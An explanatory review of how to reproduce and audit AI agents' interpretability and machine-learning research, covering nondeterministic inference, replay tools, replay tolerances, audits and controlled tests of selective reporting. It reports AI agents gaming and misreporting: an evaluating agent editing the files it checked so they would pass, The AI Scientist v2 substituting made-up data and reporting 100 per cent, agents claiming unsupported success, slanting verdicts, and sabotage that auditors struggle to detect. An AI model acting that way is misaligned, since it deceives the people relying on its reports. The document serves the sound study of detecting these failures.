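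A rerun can produce different wording and still give the same result. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports tests in which between 49 and 100 per cent of greedy outputs changed with numerical precision. On a set of programming tasks, however, one small model's code had the same test outcomes at both precisions, although its token-level agreement was only 32 per cent. A reviewer should therefore compare both the text and whatever the agent measured in it, such as whether a story is happy.

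A reviewer can also separate rounding error from the differences that build up once two runs choose different tokens. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) describes teacher forcing, in which the experimenter feeds both runs the same tokens, regardless of what each would have chosen. To check a steering experiment, a reviewer could feed the logged story back to the steered model and compare the logits at each position with those from the original run. Small differences throughout would suggest rounding error, while a large difference at the first token would suggest that the rerun used a different vector, scale or layer.

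### Thirty responses instead of one

A single sampled response is weak evidence of what a model usually does. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system in which an agent finds an odd behaviour, edits the prompt to test a possible cause and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 responses. The agent tests 5 to 15 edits per investigation, and the record includes every edited prompt and the outputs.

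In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30. A second sample should show a similarly large gap, though not necessarily the same counts.

Karvonen and colleagues also allow for chance when they label the results. They count a claim that an edit matters as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed by at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, chance alone would produce a change of at least 50 points less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With 10 before and 10 after, it would do so about 4 per cent of the time. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*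 (2026) reuses the CHIVE method with 10 responses per edit, which takes less compute but gives noisier results.

CHIVE changes prompts, not the model's internals, but the same approach would work for steering. An agent could log 30 steered and 30 unsteered responses.

### What deterministic modes cost

A reviewer running the target model on a private machine can remove the batch-size problem without slowing the run by using the batch size in the log. This is harder on a shared server, where fixing the order of additions slows the run. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 requests required deterministic output, a server's total output fell by 56 per cent, because all 11 then had to use the slower kernels.

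The slowdown from making generation deterministic has since shrunk. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, recheck it in fixed-size blocks and redo any tokens that fail the check. Other systems keep the fast kernels and fix the batch size. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15 to 324 per cent more output than with batch-invariant kernels, and *BlockLock* (2026) reports a slowdown of 5.4 to 6.9 per cent. Xin and colleagues fix the values that determine which kernel runs. Their system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, while the deterministic modes built into two common servers took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long.

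The built-in deterministic modes don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them in SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode returned identical logits in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, both programs still produced mismatches, and in one configuration only 193 of 296 pairs matched when the batch changed. A reviewer should test a deterministic mode on the target model before relying on it. Qin and colleagues also point out that a deterministic system can still compute the wrong logits.

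Matching results across GPU types is a separate problem. Yuan and colleagues estimate that full 32-bit precision doubles memory use and running time. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which saves 34 per cent of the memory, but a few answers still differ. Cooper and colleagues also kept the order of additions constant. Their version returned identical bits on all three GPUs for the matrix multiplications they tested, and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

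None of this helps if the agent intervened through different software. Aamir and Bin Adil needed TransformerLens, an interpretability library, for their ablations. The same Llama-3.1-8B weights produced repetitive loops in 13 per cent of conversations in TransformerLens, against less than 1 per cent in their usual, faster software. They therefore ran both the ablated and the unablated model in TransformerLens. A reviewer who ran only one of the models there could mistake the difference between the software for an effect of the ablation.

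### Playing back recorded results

Some tools guarantee an identical rerun by returning the recorded results. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) introduces agrepl, which stores everything an agent exchanges with outside services. When the agent's program runs again, agrepl blocks network access and supplies the stored responses, a process described in its documentation as "a lookup, not a re-execution". All 250 test replays matched the originals.

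This is useful for debugging an agent, but it doesn't test the measurements. If a bug made the patching effect 1.3 when the correct value was 0.3, agrepl would return 1.3 every time. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) presents a similar system and describes a successful strict replay as proof that the run is reproducible. That proof covers the agent's program and its stored inputs, but not the target model, which the replay may not run again.

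Replay tools also differ in what they compare. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels of comparison, from the set of tools an agent used to the full sequence of calls, arguments and results. Replaying an experiment log repeats the same calls and arguments, so only the results can differ. If the agent instead reruns the investigation, its choice of calls can differ too.

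Recorded results can still help a reviewer test the agent's reasoning. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a mode that gives a newer model the original tool results and checks whether it reaches the same conclusion. For example, a reviewer could show GLM-5.2's reading of 70.25 on a patient history without symptoms to another agent and see whether that agent also calls the reading negligible.

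### Changed, withdrawn and closed models

An investigation may involve three models: the agent, the target and a judge that grades text. If a company changes or withdraws the agent, nobody can rerun the investigation with the original agent, but a reviewer can still replay the recorded calls. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment, because hosted models change over time.

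Losing the judge model is less serious if the log contains the text it graded. Aamir and Bin Adil published their transcripts and the verdicts of a date-stamped version of Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic withdraws that version, a reviewer can grade the same transcripts with another model. Some verdicts will probably change, since the original judge agreed with a human on only 81 per cent of 200 sampled conversations. The reviewer should measure how often the new judge agrees with the published verdicts before using it to grade replayed responses.

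The target model is the hardest part of an experiment to replace. Anyone who has saved a copy of open weights can keep running them, even if the original download page disappears. If the weights are closed, an outside reviewer can't repeat a patch or read an activation. Karvonen and colleagues write in a blog post about CHIVE that Anthropic often uses interpretability tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Outsiders can't replay those analyses without the weights.

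The company could rerun the logged calls for a reviewer, who would have to trust its account of the weights and software. A reviewer with ordinary access to the model could also test what the claimed mechanism predicts about behaviour by editing prompts and sampling responses, as CHIVE does, though several mechanisms might predict the same behaviour. Repeating the experiment on an open model would test whether the finding generalises, but a failure wouldn't show that the original log was wrong. If the company has withdrawn the model and kept its weights private, reviewers have only the stored outputs and activations.

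### Setting a tolerance

Before replaying a call, a reviewer needs to decide how large a difference to accept. The spread across repeats of the original call can set this tolerance, but the repeats should vary whatever the reviewer may be unable to match, such as the GPU and batch size. Repeats under identical conditions may give identical values and so a tolerance of zero, which a replay on almost any other GPU would exceed.

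Suppose the agent ran the patch on head 9.9 in bfloat16 instead of 32-bit precision. Eight repeats give these effects, which are invented:

| GPU | Batch of 1 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.3125 | 1.2500 | 1.3125 | 1.3750 |
| L40S | 1.3125 | 1.3750 | 1.2500 | 1.3125 |

The mean is 1.3125 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.047. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, 99 per cent of further runs should fall within this distance of the mean:

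tolerance = t × s × √(1 + 1/n) = 3.50 × 0.047 × √(1 + 1/8) ≈ 0.18

Here n is the number of repeats, and t is a standard statistical multiplier that allows for having only eight. A replayed value of 1.4375 differs from the mean by 0.125, which is consistent with the log, but a value of 1.0 differs by 0.31 and needs an explanation. In a log of 212 entries, about two correct entries would fall outside their tolerances by chance, so the reviewer should repeat any failed call at a few batch sizes before reporting a discrepancy.

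A tolerance of 0.18 is too wide to confirm an effect of 0.1. In 32-bit precision the spread would be far smaller, and a tolerance of 0.001 might be reasonable. A replayed value of 1.32 would then disagree with a logged 1.30, whereas in bfloat16 the same gap would be within the expected spread. A real disagreement may still have an innocent cause. In one of the audits described in the next section, for example, the choice of data changed the correlation for an acronym circuit.

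For sampled text, the reviewer compares rates. If a behaviour appears in 26 of 30 steered responses in the log and in 22 of 30 in the replay, the gap is 13 percentage points. Sampling alone gives such a gap a standard error of about 10 points, so the two results are compatible. If it appears in only 15 of 30 in the replay, the gap is 37 points, about three times its standard error, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

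## Audits that reran the code behind interpretability reports

In February 2026, Bai and colleagues, a group led from the University of Chicago, published an audit of 30 interpretability projects, 20 by an AI agent and 10 by people. They built a second agent, MechEvalAgent, which reads a project's files, runs its code and fills in a checklist. Human experts also ran the code and independently filled in the same checklist. The audit's results give an idea of how often such projects fail, and the individual cases show when a reviewer has to run something to notice a problem.

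### Thirty projects and one checklist

The projects fall into three groups of ten. In the first group, the research agent received a goal and a hypothesis from a published paper to test, for example by finding the circuit for indirect object identification. In the second, it received an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The third group consists of repositories from published human research, including well-known work on where GPT models store facts. The research agent recorded its work in Scribe notebooks.

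Each project needed a plan, a report and documented, runnable code. Researchers rarely publish their plans, so for the human projects Bai and colleagues extracted the goal, claims and method from the paper. In *MechEvalAgents*, an earlier post on the same work, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that an agent's record should also include its detours. These show whether the agent changed its hypothesis when the evidence went against it, and human papers usually leave them out.

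The checklist has 23 yes-or-no items, some of which don't apply to every project. The coherence items cover whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code carries out the plan, whether the effects are large enough to matter, whether the agent justified its choices, and whether the main results have error bars or significance tests. For the agent's projects, they also cover whether it followed its instructions. MechEvalAgent checks all of these items by comparing the files with each other, without running any code.

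To test reproducibility, MechEvalAgent first runs the code block by block. It checks that each block works, computes what it should, adds something new and serves the project's goal. Then a fresh session of the same model tries to reproduce the results from the plan and the code. This session can't see the report, so it can't copy the expected numbers. A separate agent compares the two sets of results and accepts a difference of up to 5 per cent. The procedure is looser than a replay because the fresh session can write its own version of an experiment instead of running the original call.

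To test generalizability, the agent has up to three attempts to find another model or new data on which the finding holds, and one success is enough to pass.

Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and passed an item only if it passed in all three runs. This guards against one overly lenient run, but it also makes sound items more likely to fail. If MechEvalAgent wrongly failed a sound item 5 per cent of the time, independently in each run, the item would fail overall about 14 per cent of the time.

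### How often the projects failed

More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence item. The human repositories did only slightly better than the agent's work:

| Group | Checklist items passed | Agreement with the human expert | Human time per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, replicating a paper | 75.0% | 86.4% | 1.0 hours |
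| Agent, open question | 75.7% | 80.5% | 2.3 hours |
| Human-written repository | 78.9% | 80.5% | 3.35 hours |

A project can fail on reproducibility because one block crashes or duplicates another, even if every number in the report is right, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the findings were wrong. Crashes often came early in the research agent's notebooks, for instance when it got the shape of an attention head's output wrong, and it fixed them in the next few blocks. The human experts and MechEvalAgent agreed least about duplication, in only 30 to 40 per cent of projects. MechEvalAgent flagged blocks that the research agent had copied to run on new inputs, and the human experts usually didn't.

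Other failures left a reviewer with nothing to run. One human-written repository, for a method of erasing concepts from a language model, lacked the code for its paper's probes of the model's activations and tests against adversarial attacks. Another contained a notebook that wouldn't open because its file was missing a closing bracket.

Most coherence failures came from missing error bars or significance tests. All 20 of the agent's projects failed that item, as did 4 of the 10 human ones. These 24 projects are 80 per cent of the sample, so this omission alone could account for the entire coherence figure. Two rarer problems are more worrying. The code didn't match the plan in 23.3 per cent of projects, and important choices or conclusions lacked justification in the same percentage, though the two groups may overlap.

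The human experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported 51 that the experts had missed, mostly in reproducibility and generalizability, which take people the longest to check. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for projects done by an AI agent and about an hour for those done by people.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts more than 80 per cent of the time overall, but an evaluator that passed everything might have done about as well. Thirty projects give roughly 600 verdicts, and if each of the 87 failures was one checklist item, about 85 per cent of the experts' verdicts were passes. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures, which is better evidence that it works.

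Bai and colleagues also tested one evaluator that saw only the final report and another that saw the whole repository but couldn't run anything. Their agreement with the experts fell to about 45 per cent on average. Both tended to mark items as failed too readily, especially on generalizability, so part of the drop came from false alarms. A reviewer who can't run the code may therefore reject sound work as well as accept bad work.

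### An acronym circuit scored on 20 examples

In one replication project, a research agent looked for the components that let a model complete acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". It scored its circuit with a correlation between logits and reported 0.66. The human expert found no problem, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs. The two circuits overlapped, so the difference had to come from the scoring. The research agent's code used only the first 20 examples (`examples[:20]`), which the agent hadn't mentioned. MechEvalAgent had followed the written instructions and used the full dataset.

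A strict replay would not have revealed the discrepancy either. The restriction to 20 examples is part of the logged call, so executing the call again should return 0.66. A second agent found the discrepancy by running the test as the instructions described it. A careful reader could have noticed `[:20]` in the code, but the restriction isn't visible in the recorded output, and only a new run could show how much it mattered.

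The difference between the correlation of 0.66 on 20 examples and 0.72 on the full dataset probably mattered little. If each example contributed one data point, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure is about 0.31 to 0.85, and 0.72 is well inside it. An error bar would have shown readers how rough the estimate was. The circuit also scored better on the full dataset, so there is no sign that the agent chose the 20 examples to flatter its result.

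Ding and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem in benchmarks where agents replicate papers. An agent runs an easier version of the task, perhaps on a subset of the data, and declares the original task complete. Publishing the code doesn't expose the substitution, because the easier version does run. To detect it, a reviewer needs to compare the code with a specification of the data and metric written before the run.

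### Two conclusions that contradicted their own results

In the project on indirect object identification, the agent measured how much of the model's behaviour its circuit retained. It divided the circuit's average logit difference between the two names by the full model's. A circuit that fully reproduced the behaviour would score 100 per cent, but this one scored −4.2 per cent. If the full model's average difference were 3.56, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small, the circuit's would be about −0.15, a slight preference for the wrong name. The agent nevertheless wrote that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

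MechEvalAgent found the contradiction by comparing the report with the recorded output, which didn't require rerunning the code. A replay that returned −4.2 per cent might even have reassured a reviewer who was only checking whether the numbers matched. The human expert also objected, but wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

Bai and colleagues suspect that the research agent remembered the published circuit from its training data. If so, its experiment had no influence on its conclusion. The published circuit may well be real, but the agent's test did not support the one it had found.

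New experiments could help explain why the score was so low. The agent may have chosen the wrong heads, or the test may have been faulty. If the agent used zero ablation, for example, a reviewer could repeat the test with mean ablation, but that would be a new intervention, not a replay.

In its project on unanswerable questions, the agent ablated the circuit that it thought recognised such questions and, as a control, compared the effect with that of a random ablation. The circuit's effect was only 0.73 times as large. Removing components that matter for a behaviour should do much more damage than removing random ones, yet the agent still presented the circuit as important. It also gave no reason for the circuit's size.

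Here too, reading the recorded output was enough. A defender of the circuit could argue that the random set happened to include an important component, or that backup heads compensated when the circuit was ablated. A reviewer could test the first possibility by ablating 100 different random sets. But even if either explanation were right, the 0.73 wouldn't be evidence for the circuit.

### How far to trust the audit

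The human experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each project, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree, which is the natural standard for judging MechEvalAgent. The same three people rated the quality of its assessments above 4.7 out of 5 under every heading. These ratings, from people who had helped to develop the system, are the main evidence that the 51 extra failures were real. The count is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives an average of 4.57 extra issues per project, or about 137 in total, not 51.

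In early runs, the evaluating agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. The agent also sometimes ran selected functions instead of the exact code required, or silently altered code it had copied. It tended to pass ambiguous items. The strict three-run rule offsets some of this leniency, but agreement with the experts was higher, at 89.4 per cent, when two passes out of three were enough.

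The simplest safeguard for a plain replay is to run it without an agent. A short script can execute the logged calls on a read-only copy of the files, and an agent can then help interpret any differences.

Human reviewers made mistakes that access to the code could correct. In a project on how models represent uncertainty, an expert criticised the research agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but the code switched models only if the first one failed to load. But the experts found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, the agent reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron as if it applied to the whole task. An expert noticed that the value came from the translation task alone.

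### Tying each claim to a run

All of these checks happened after the agent had written its report. Software can also block a claim earlier if no experiment supports it. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that does this for machine-learning tasks, with one check before the code runs and another afterwards.

Before the run, the agent submits a contract that specifies a run identifier, the metrics with their allowed ranges, the files the run must produce and a final status of "finished". Three reviewing agents must all approve the contract, and they reject placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, EviBound looks up the identifier in MLflow, a tool for recording machine-learning experiments. It checks that the run exists and has finished, that the required files are present and, if the contract requires it, that the metrics fall within their ranges.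 The agent gets at most two retries at each stage.

Chen tested three versions of the system on eight small tasks, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it was only prompted to criticise its own work, the agent claimed success on all eight, but none had the required evidence in MLflow. With only the check after the run, two of the eight tasks lacked valid evidence. With both checks, EviBound verified seven tasks and blocked one whose contract contained placeholders. Total running time rose by about 8.3 per cent, from 24 minutes to 26.

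Chen reports that false claims fell from 100 to 25 to 0 per cent, but the comparison doesn't fully support this. Logging to MLflow was optional in the prompt-only version, so a task that the agent completed without logging would count as a false claim. In the version with one check, the check correctly rejected both faulty tasks, so neither claim would have reached a report. In those two cases, the benefit of the earlier check was avoiding wasted runs.

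The sample is also very small. Chen ran each task once per version, reasoning that a run identifier either exists or doesn't. That is true of the lookup, but an agent can log its files on one attempt and fail to log them on the next. Such a failure was part of what went wrong in one of the two rejected tasks. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the version with one check verified five tasks or six.

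A check like EviBound's should catch an interpretability report that describes an ablation the agent never ran, because the agent would have no run to cite. It would probably accept the acronym score, since the run finished and 0.66 is a plausible correlation. Ding and colleagues point out that experiment trackers can confirm that a run is repeatable under its recorded settings, but not that the agent computed the metric on the data it named.

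EviBound would accept the retained performance of −4.2 per cent if the contract required only a number, but would block it if the contract required at least 50 per cent. After blocking it, EviBound would send the task back for "contract refinement", and the agent might lower the threshold. A reviewer could notice the change only if the log kept both versions of the contract.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) instead organises the record of an agent's session for a human auditor. It keeps the original trace, groups its entries into larger steps, and builds a graph that connects each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on data analysis and coding, where the graph shows, among other things, which files an output came from, what the agent repaired and how much of the work it validated.

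With such a graph, a reviewer of the indirect-object project could go straight from the words "strongly supports" to the cell containing −4.2 per cent. This would save time, but somebody would still have to judge what the figure means. If software labelled that cell as support because the agent had cited it, the graph would repeat the agent's mistake.

### From a reproduced number to a supported mechanism

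A successful replay shows that a call gives a particular number, but not that the number supports the mechanism in the report. Google Research's *Science One Framework* makes a similar distinction in its standard for AI-written research. It requires completeness, meaning that every claim has a recorded chain of evidence, and correctness, meaning that the chain supports the claim. EviBound and LEDGER mainly help with completeness. The −4.2 per cent result was complete in this sense, since the code, output and conclusion were all on record.

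An agent's code may not measure what the agent says it measures, in which case a replay would repeat the wrong test. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists method descriptions that don't match the implementation among the failures that a polished paper can hide. Bai and colleagues found validation code that checked only whether an item was in a list, when it should have checked whether the task was valid. Bai, Holtzman and Tan describe agents that claimed to have validated a mechanism causally when their checks weren't causal.

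An agent may also run correct code but attach the resulting number to the wrong claim, as with the +0.13 from a single translation task. A reviewer can catch this by tracing the number back to the call that produced it and checking the inputs. *AutoResearch*, a system that writes papers from executed experiments, makes such tracing easier by keeping a history of how its evidence changed. *AutoResearch* (2026) still warns that "Provenance integrity is not a certificate of scientific validity."

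A correct and accurately described number can still fit more than one mechanism. Ding and colleagues note that a wrong mechanism can produce a correct number, even when the check is an executable test against real data. Suppose a replay confirms that patching head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by 1.3. The head might copy the name "Mary" to the output itself, or it might send a signal that a later head needs to copy the name. Patching it would lower the logit difference in either case. To tell which explanation is right, the agent could patch head 9.9 again while holding the later heads at their original values. Most of the 1.3 drop should remain if the head copies the name itself, and most of it should disappear if the head works through a later one.

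## Controlled tests of selective reporting and of finding it in logs

An audit of finished work can find a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, but it can rarely show that an agent picked a result because it looked good. To test for that, researchers have changed the results an agent sees, or the instructions it gets, and kept everything else the same. Most of these experiments come from machine learning and social science, so their results don't apply directly to interpretability.

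### Swapping the test scores

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Each system runs many experiments, then uses a language model to choose which one to develop further or report.

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training data, compare versions on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version handles new cases. If they choose the version by its test score, that score is no longer a fair estimate, because that version may have scored well by luck.

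Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have appeared in the training data of the systems' language models. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule about the shapes and colours determines whether to accept or reject it. The researchers gave the systems 20,000 labelled sequences for training and told them to tune on the validation data.

Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each project's logs, chosen so that training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. In the control condition, the system's selection step received the real scores. In the manipulated condition, the test scores were inverted, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and vice versa. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both conditions. Each system had 200 trials per condition,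 ten for each of 20 projects.

| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted | AI Scientist v2, real scores | AI Scientist v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

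When the scores were inverted, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in 49 per cent of trials, but it never chose that candidate with the real scores. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10 per cent of trials with inverted scores and 1 per cent with real ones. The systems may differ because The AI Scientist v2 compares all five candidates at once, which makes the highest test score easy to spot, while Agent Laboratory gives each candidate its own score between 0 and 1.

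Only the test scores changed, so this is strong evidence that they influenced the choice. It is weaker evidence about how much harm results in ordinary use, because validation and test scores usually agree there, and a system that chose by test score would mostly pick the candidate it should have picked anyway. The 200 trials also come from only 20 projects, so they provide less information than trials from 200 separate projects would. Luo and colleagues recorded which candidate each system chose, but not what would have been reported about the other four in a finished paper.

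### Arbitrary choices that look like cherry-picking

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems would choose easy datasets. They offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under random names, along with the best score that earlier methods had supposedly reached on each. The AI Scientist v2 took 47.1 per cent of its choices from the easiest of five tiers when the scores were shown and 18.0 per cent when they were missing, which is close to what random choice would give. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were, in 82.4 per cent of the runs in which it chose datasets.

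The experiment on metrics provided two equally reasonable accuracy measures and corrupted some test labels so that one measure came out lower. Neither system consistently reported the higher one. Agent Laboratory again followed the order of the list. When one of the measures was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the corruption had lowered it. To a reviewer who saw only the other ten runs, this would have looked like deliberate selection. A log that shows two metrics computed and one reported is therefore ambiguous unless someone also varies the order in which they are listed.

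In another test, Luo and colleagues found a problem they had not been looking for. They randomly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored about 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs. It often replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up, and the finished papers sometimes failed to mention this. It had not trained on the test data. The acronym circuit scored on 20 examples involved a similar substitution on a smaller scale, and in both cases the substitution was visible in the code.

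### What an auditor finds with and without the log

Luo and colleagues then measured how much logs help an auditor, in this case the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, working from written instructions for each type of fault. For each type, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and labelled them by hand. The auditor judged every project twice, first from the task and the finished paper, then with the code and execution logs as well. For selective reporting, the logs covered all the experiments the system had tried.

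With the paper alone, the auditor found selective reporting in 32 per cent of the affected projects and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the clean ones, so its flags were very weak evidence of selective reporting. With the logs and code, it caught 67 per cent of the affected projects, about twice as many, but still wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the clean ones.

For data leakage, where a system trains on its test data, the auditor's catches rose from 47 to 83 per cent and its false alarms fell from 56 to 22 per cent. A reader with the code can usually tell whether leakage occurred. Selective reporting is harder to establish because honest research can also produce a log with many experiments and a report with one, so the auditor has to judge why the system chose as it did.

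These figures have several limitations. Leakage and metric misuse were rare in the systems' own output, so Luo and colleagues planted examples by editing the code and logs. Planted faults may be more obvious than natural ones. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 ran on language models that are now old, from 2025 or earlier, and a current auditor would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The auditor's printed instructions for selective reporting also end with the question "Does the paper involve data leakage?" This may be a copying error in the paper's appendix, but if the experiment used the same wording, some of the answers may have been about the wrong fault.

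### What a flag means when most reports are sound

Half of the projects in this test were affected by design. Among real reports the proportion is probably different, and it changes what a flag means. Let p be the proportion of reports affected by selection, T the share of affected reports that the auditor flags, and F the share of clean reports that it flags:

share of flagged reports that are affected = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

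Suppose that 20 per cent of reports are affected. This number is an assumption for the sake of the example (the next section covers the rates that researchers have observed). With the logs and code, the share is 0.2 × 0.67 / (0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.27), or about 38 per cent. For 1,000 reports, the counts would be:

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Affected and flagged | 64 | 134 |
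| Clean but flagged | 200 | 216 |
| Affected but cleared | 136 | 66 |
| Clean and cleared | 600 | 584 |
| Share of flagged reports that are affected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of cleared reports that are affected | 18% | 10% |

Even with complete logs, an editor who rejected every flagged report would reject more sound reports than unsound ones. About one in ten of the reports that the auditor cleared would still be affected by selective reporting. If the auditor sees only the paper, the audit is almost worthless, because a flag raises the probability of selective reporting only from 20 to 24 per cent.

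The flags can still save time if a person follows them up. The human experts in the audit by Bai and colleagues averaged 2.2 hours per project. At that rate, checking all 1,000 reports would take 2,200 hours, or 11 hours for each affected report found. Checking only the 350 flagged with logs would take 770 hours, or a little under 6 hours for each affected report found, but would miss 66 affected reports. These figures assume that the human check is perfect, which the same audit gives reason to doubt. If only 5 per cent of reports were affected, about 12 per cent of the flags would be right, and following them up would take about 19 hours for each affected report found.

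### Newer auditors

Auditors have improved since 2025, at least on errors that contradict the record. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) introduced a research system that saves every query, result and code version in a series of checkpoints. They inserted errors into its records and asked an auditing agent to find them. The agent reached an F1 score of 96.5 per cent, a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct. By comparison, Luo and colleagues' auditor, given full logs, scored 69 per cent on selective reporting.

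Queen and colleagues also gave some human reviewers the auditing agent and others only the paper and code. The proportion of reported findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high among reviewers with the agent. Outside this test, the agent revealed that the research system had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team returned to an earlier checkpoint, blocked that access and reran the affected work.

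However, the two F1 scores measure different tasks. An auditor can find an inserted error by comparison because it conflicts with something in the record, but a selectively reported result matches the record and is misleading only because of the results the agent left out. Queen and colleagues also built both the research system and the auditor, and the auditor might perform worse on a less orderly log.

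Deliberate tampering is harder to find. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that human auditors with full research transcripts rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best models did so 73 to 74 per cent of the time.

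### Coding agents told to look for support

An agent can also slant a report without changing its experiments much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits and public health care. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had earlier tested the same hypothesis on the same survey data and reached widely varying estimates, so the agents had plenty of room to choose how to analyze the data.

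Each agent did the task 20 times under neutral instructions. In every run it wrote a plan, fitted a series of statistical models and gave a verdict on the hypothesis. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex produced 18. In another 20 runs, the instructions were to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align" with the hypothesis.

The estimates changed little. The share that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent for Claude Code and from 23.4 to 24.7 per cent for Codex. But the number of Claude Code's 20 runs whose written verdict supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18. For Codex, it rose from 3 to 5, which could easily be chance.

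A log of calls would contain the estimates but not the verdict. A reviewer who replayed every call in a typical Claude Code run under the slanted instructions would find that about three quarters of the estimates did not significantly favour the hypothesis, although the written verdict was that the hypothesis was supported.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Under the slanted instructions, 8 did. At least 10 of the 12 slanted runs without a rule ended in a verdict of support, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral runs without one.

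Their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Of the slanted runs, 18 ended in support, and only 12 had no rule, so at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have ended in support. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support. Stating a rule in the plan therefore gave little protection. Claude Code quoted its planned rule in the conclusion of only 2 slanted runs, compared with 10 neutral ones. In one run, after seeing the results, it introduced a new rule that counted how many of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant.

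Only an explicit instruction had this effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents only that they were researchers who believed the hypothesis, the average estimates barely moved, and the number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Small shifts would be hard to detect with 20 runs per condition, and for the same reason the rise from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent may be real. The experiment covers one dataset and shows a clear effect in only one of the two agents.

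*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested the writing step alone by giving a language model finished summaries of results and varying only the request for each summary. It collected 30 responses for each of 16 combinations of summary and request. When asked to be as critical as possible, the model wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses, but it never did so with a neutral request. When the study was too small to settle the question and the model was asked to search for any sign of significance, all 30 responses misdescribed the result. Most erred in the opposite direction from the request, calling the result a credible absence of an effect when the data couldn't rule one out. When the summary contained a confound, a second factor that explained the apparent effect, the model's conclusion stayed correct in all 120 responses.

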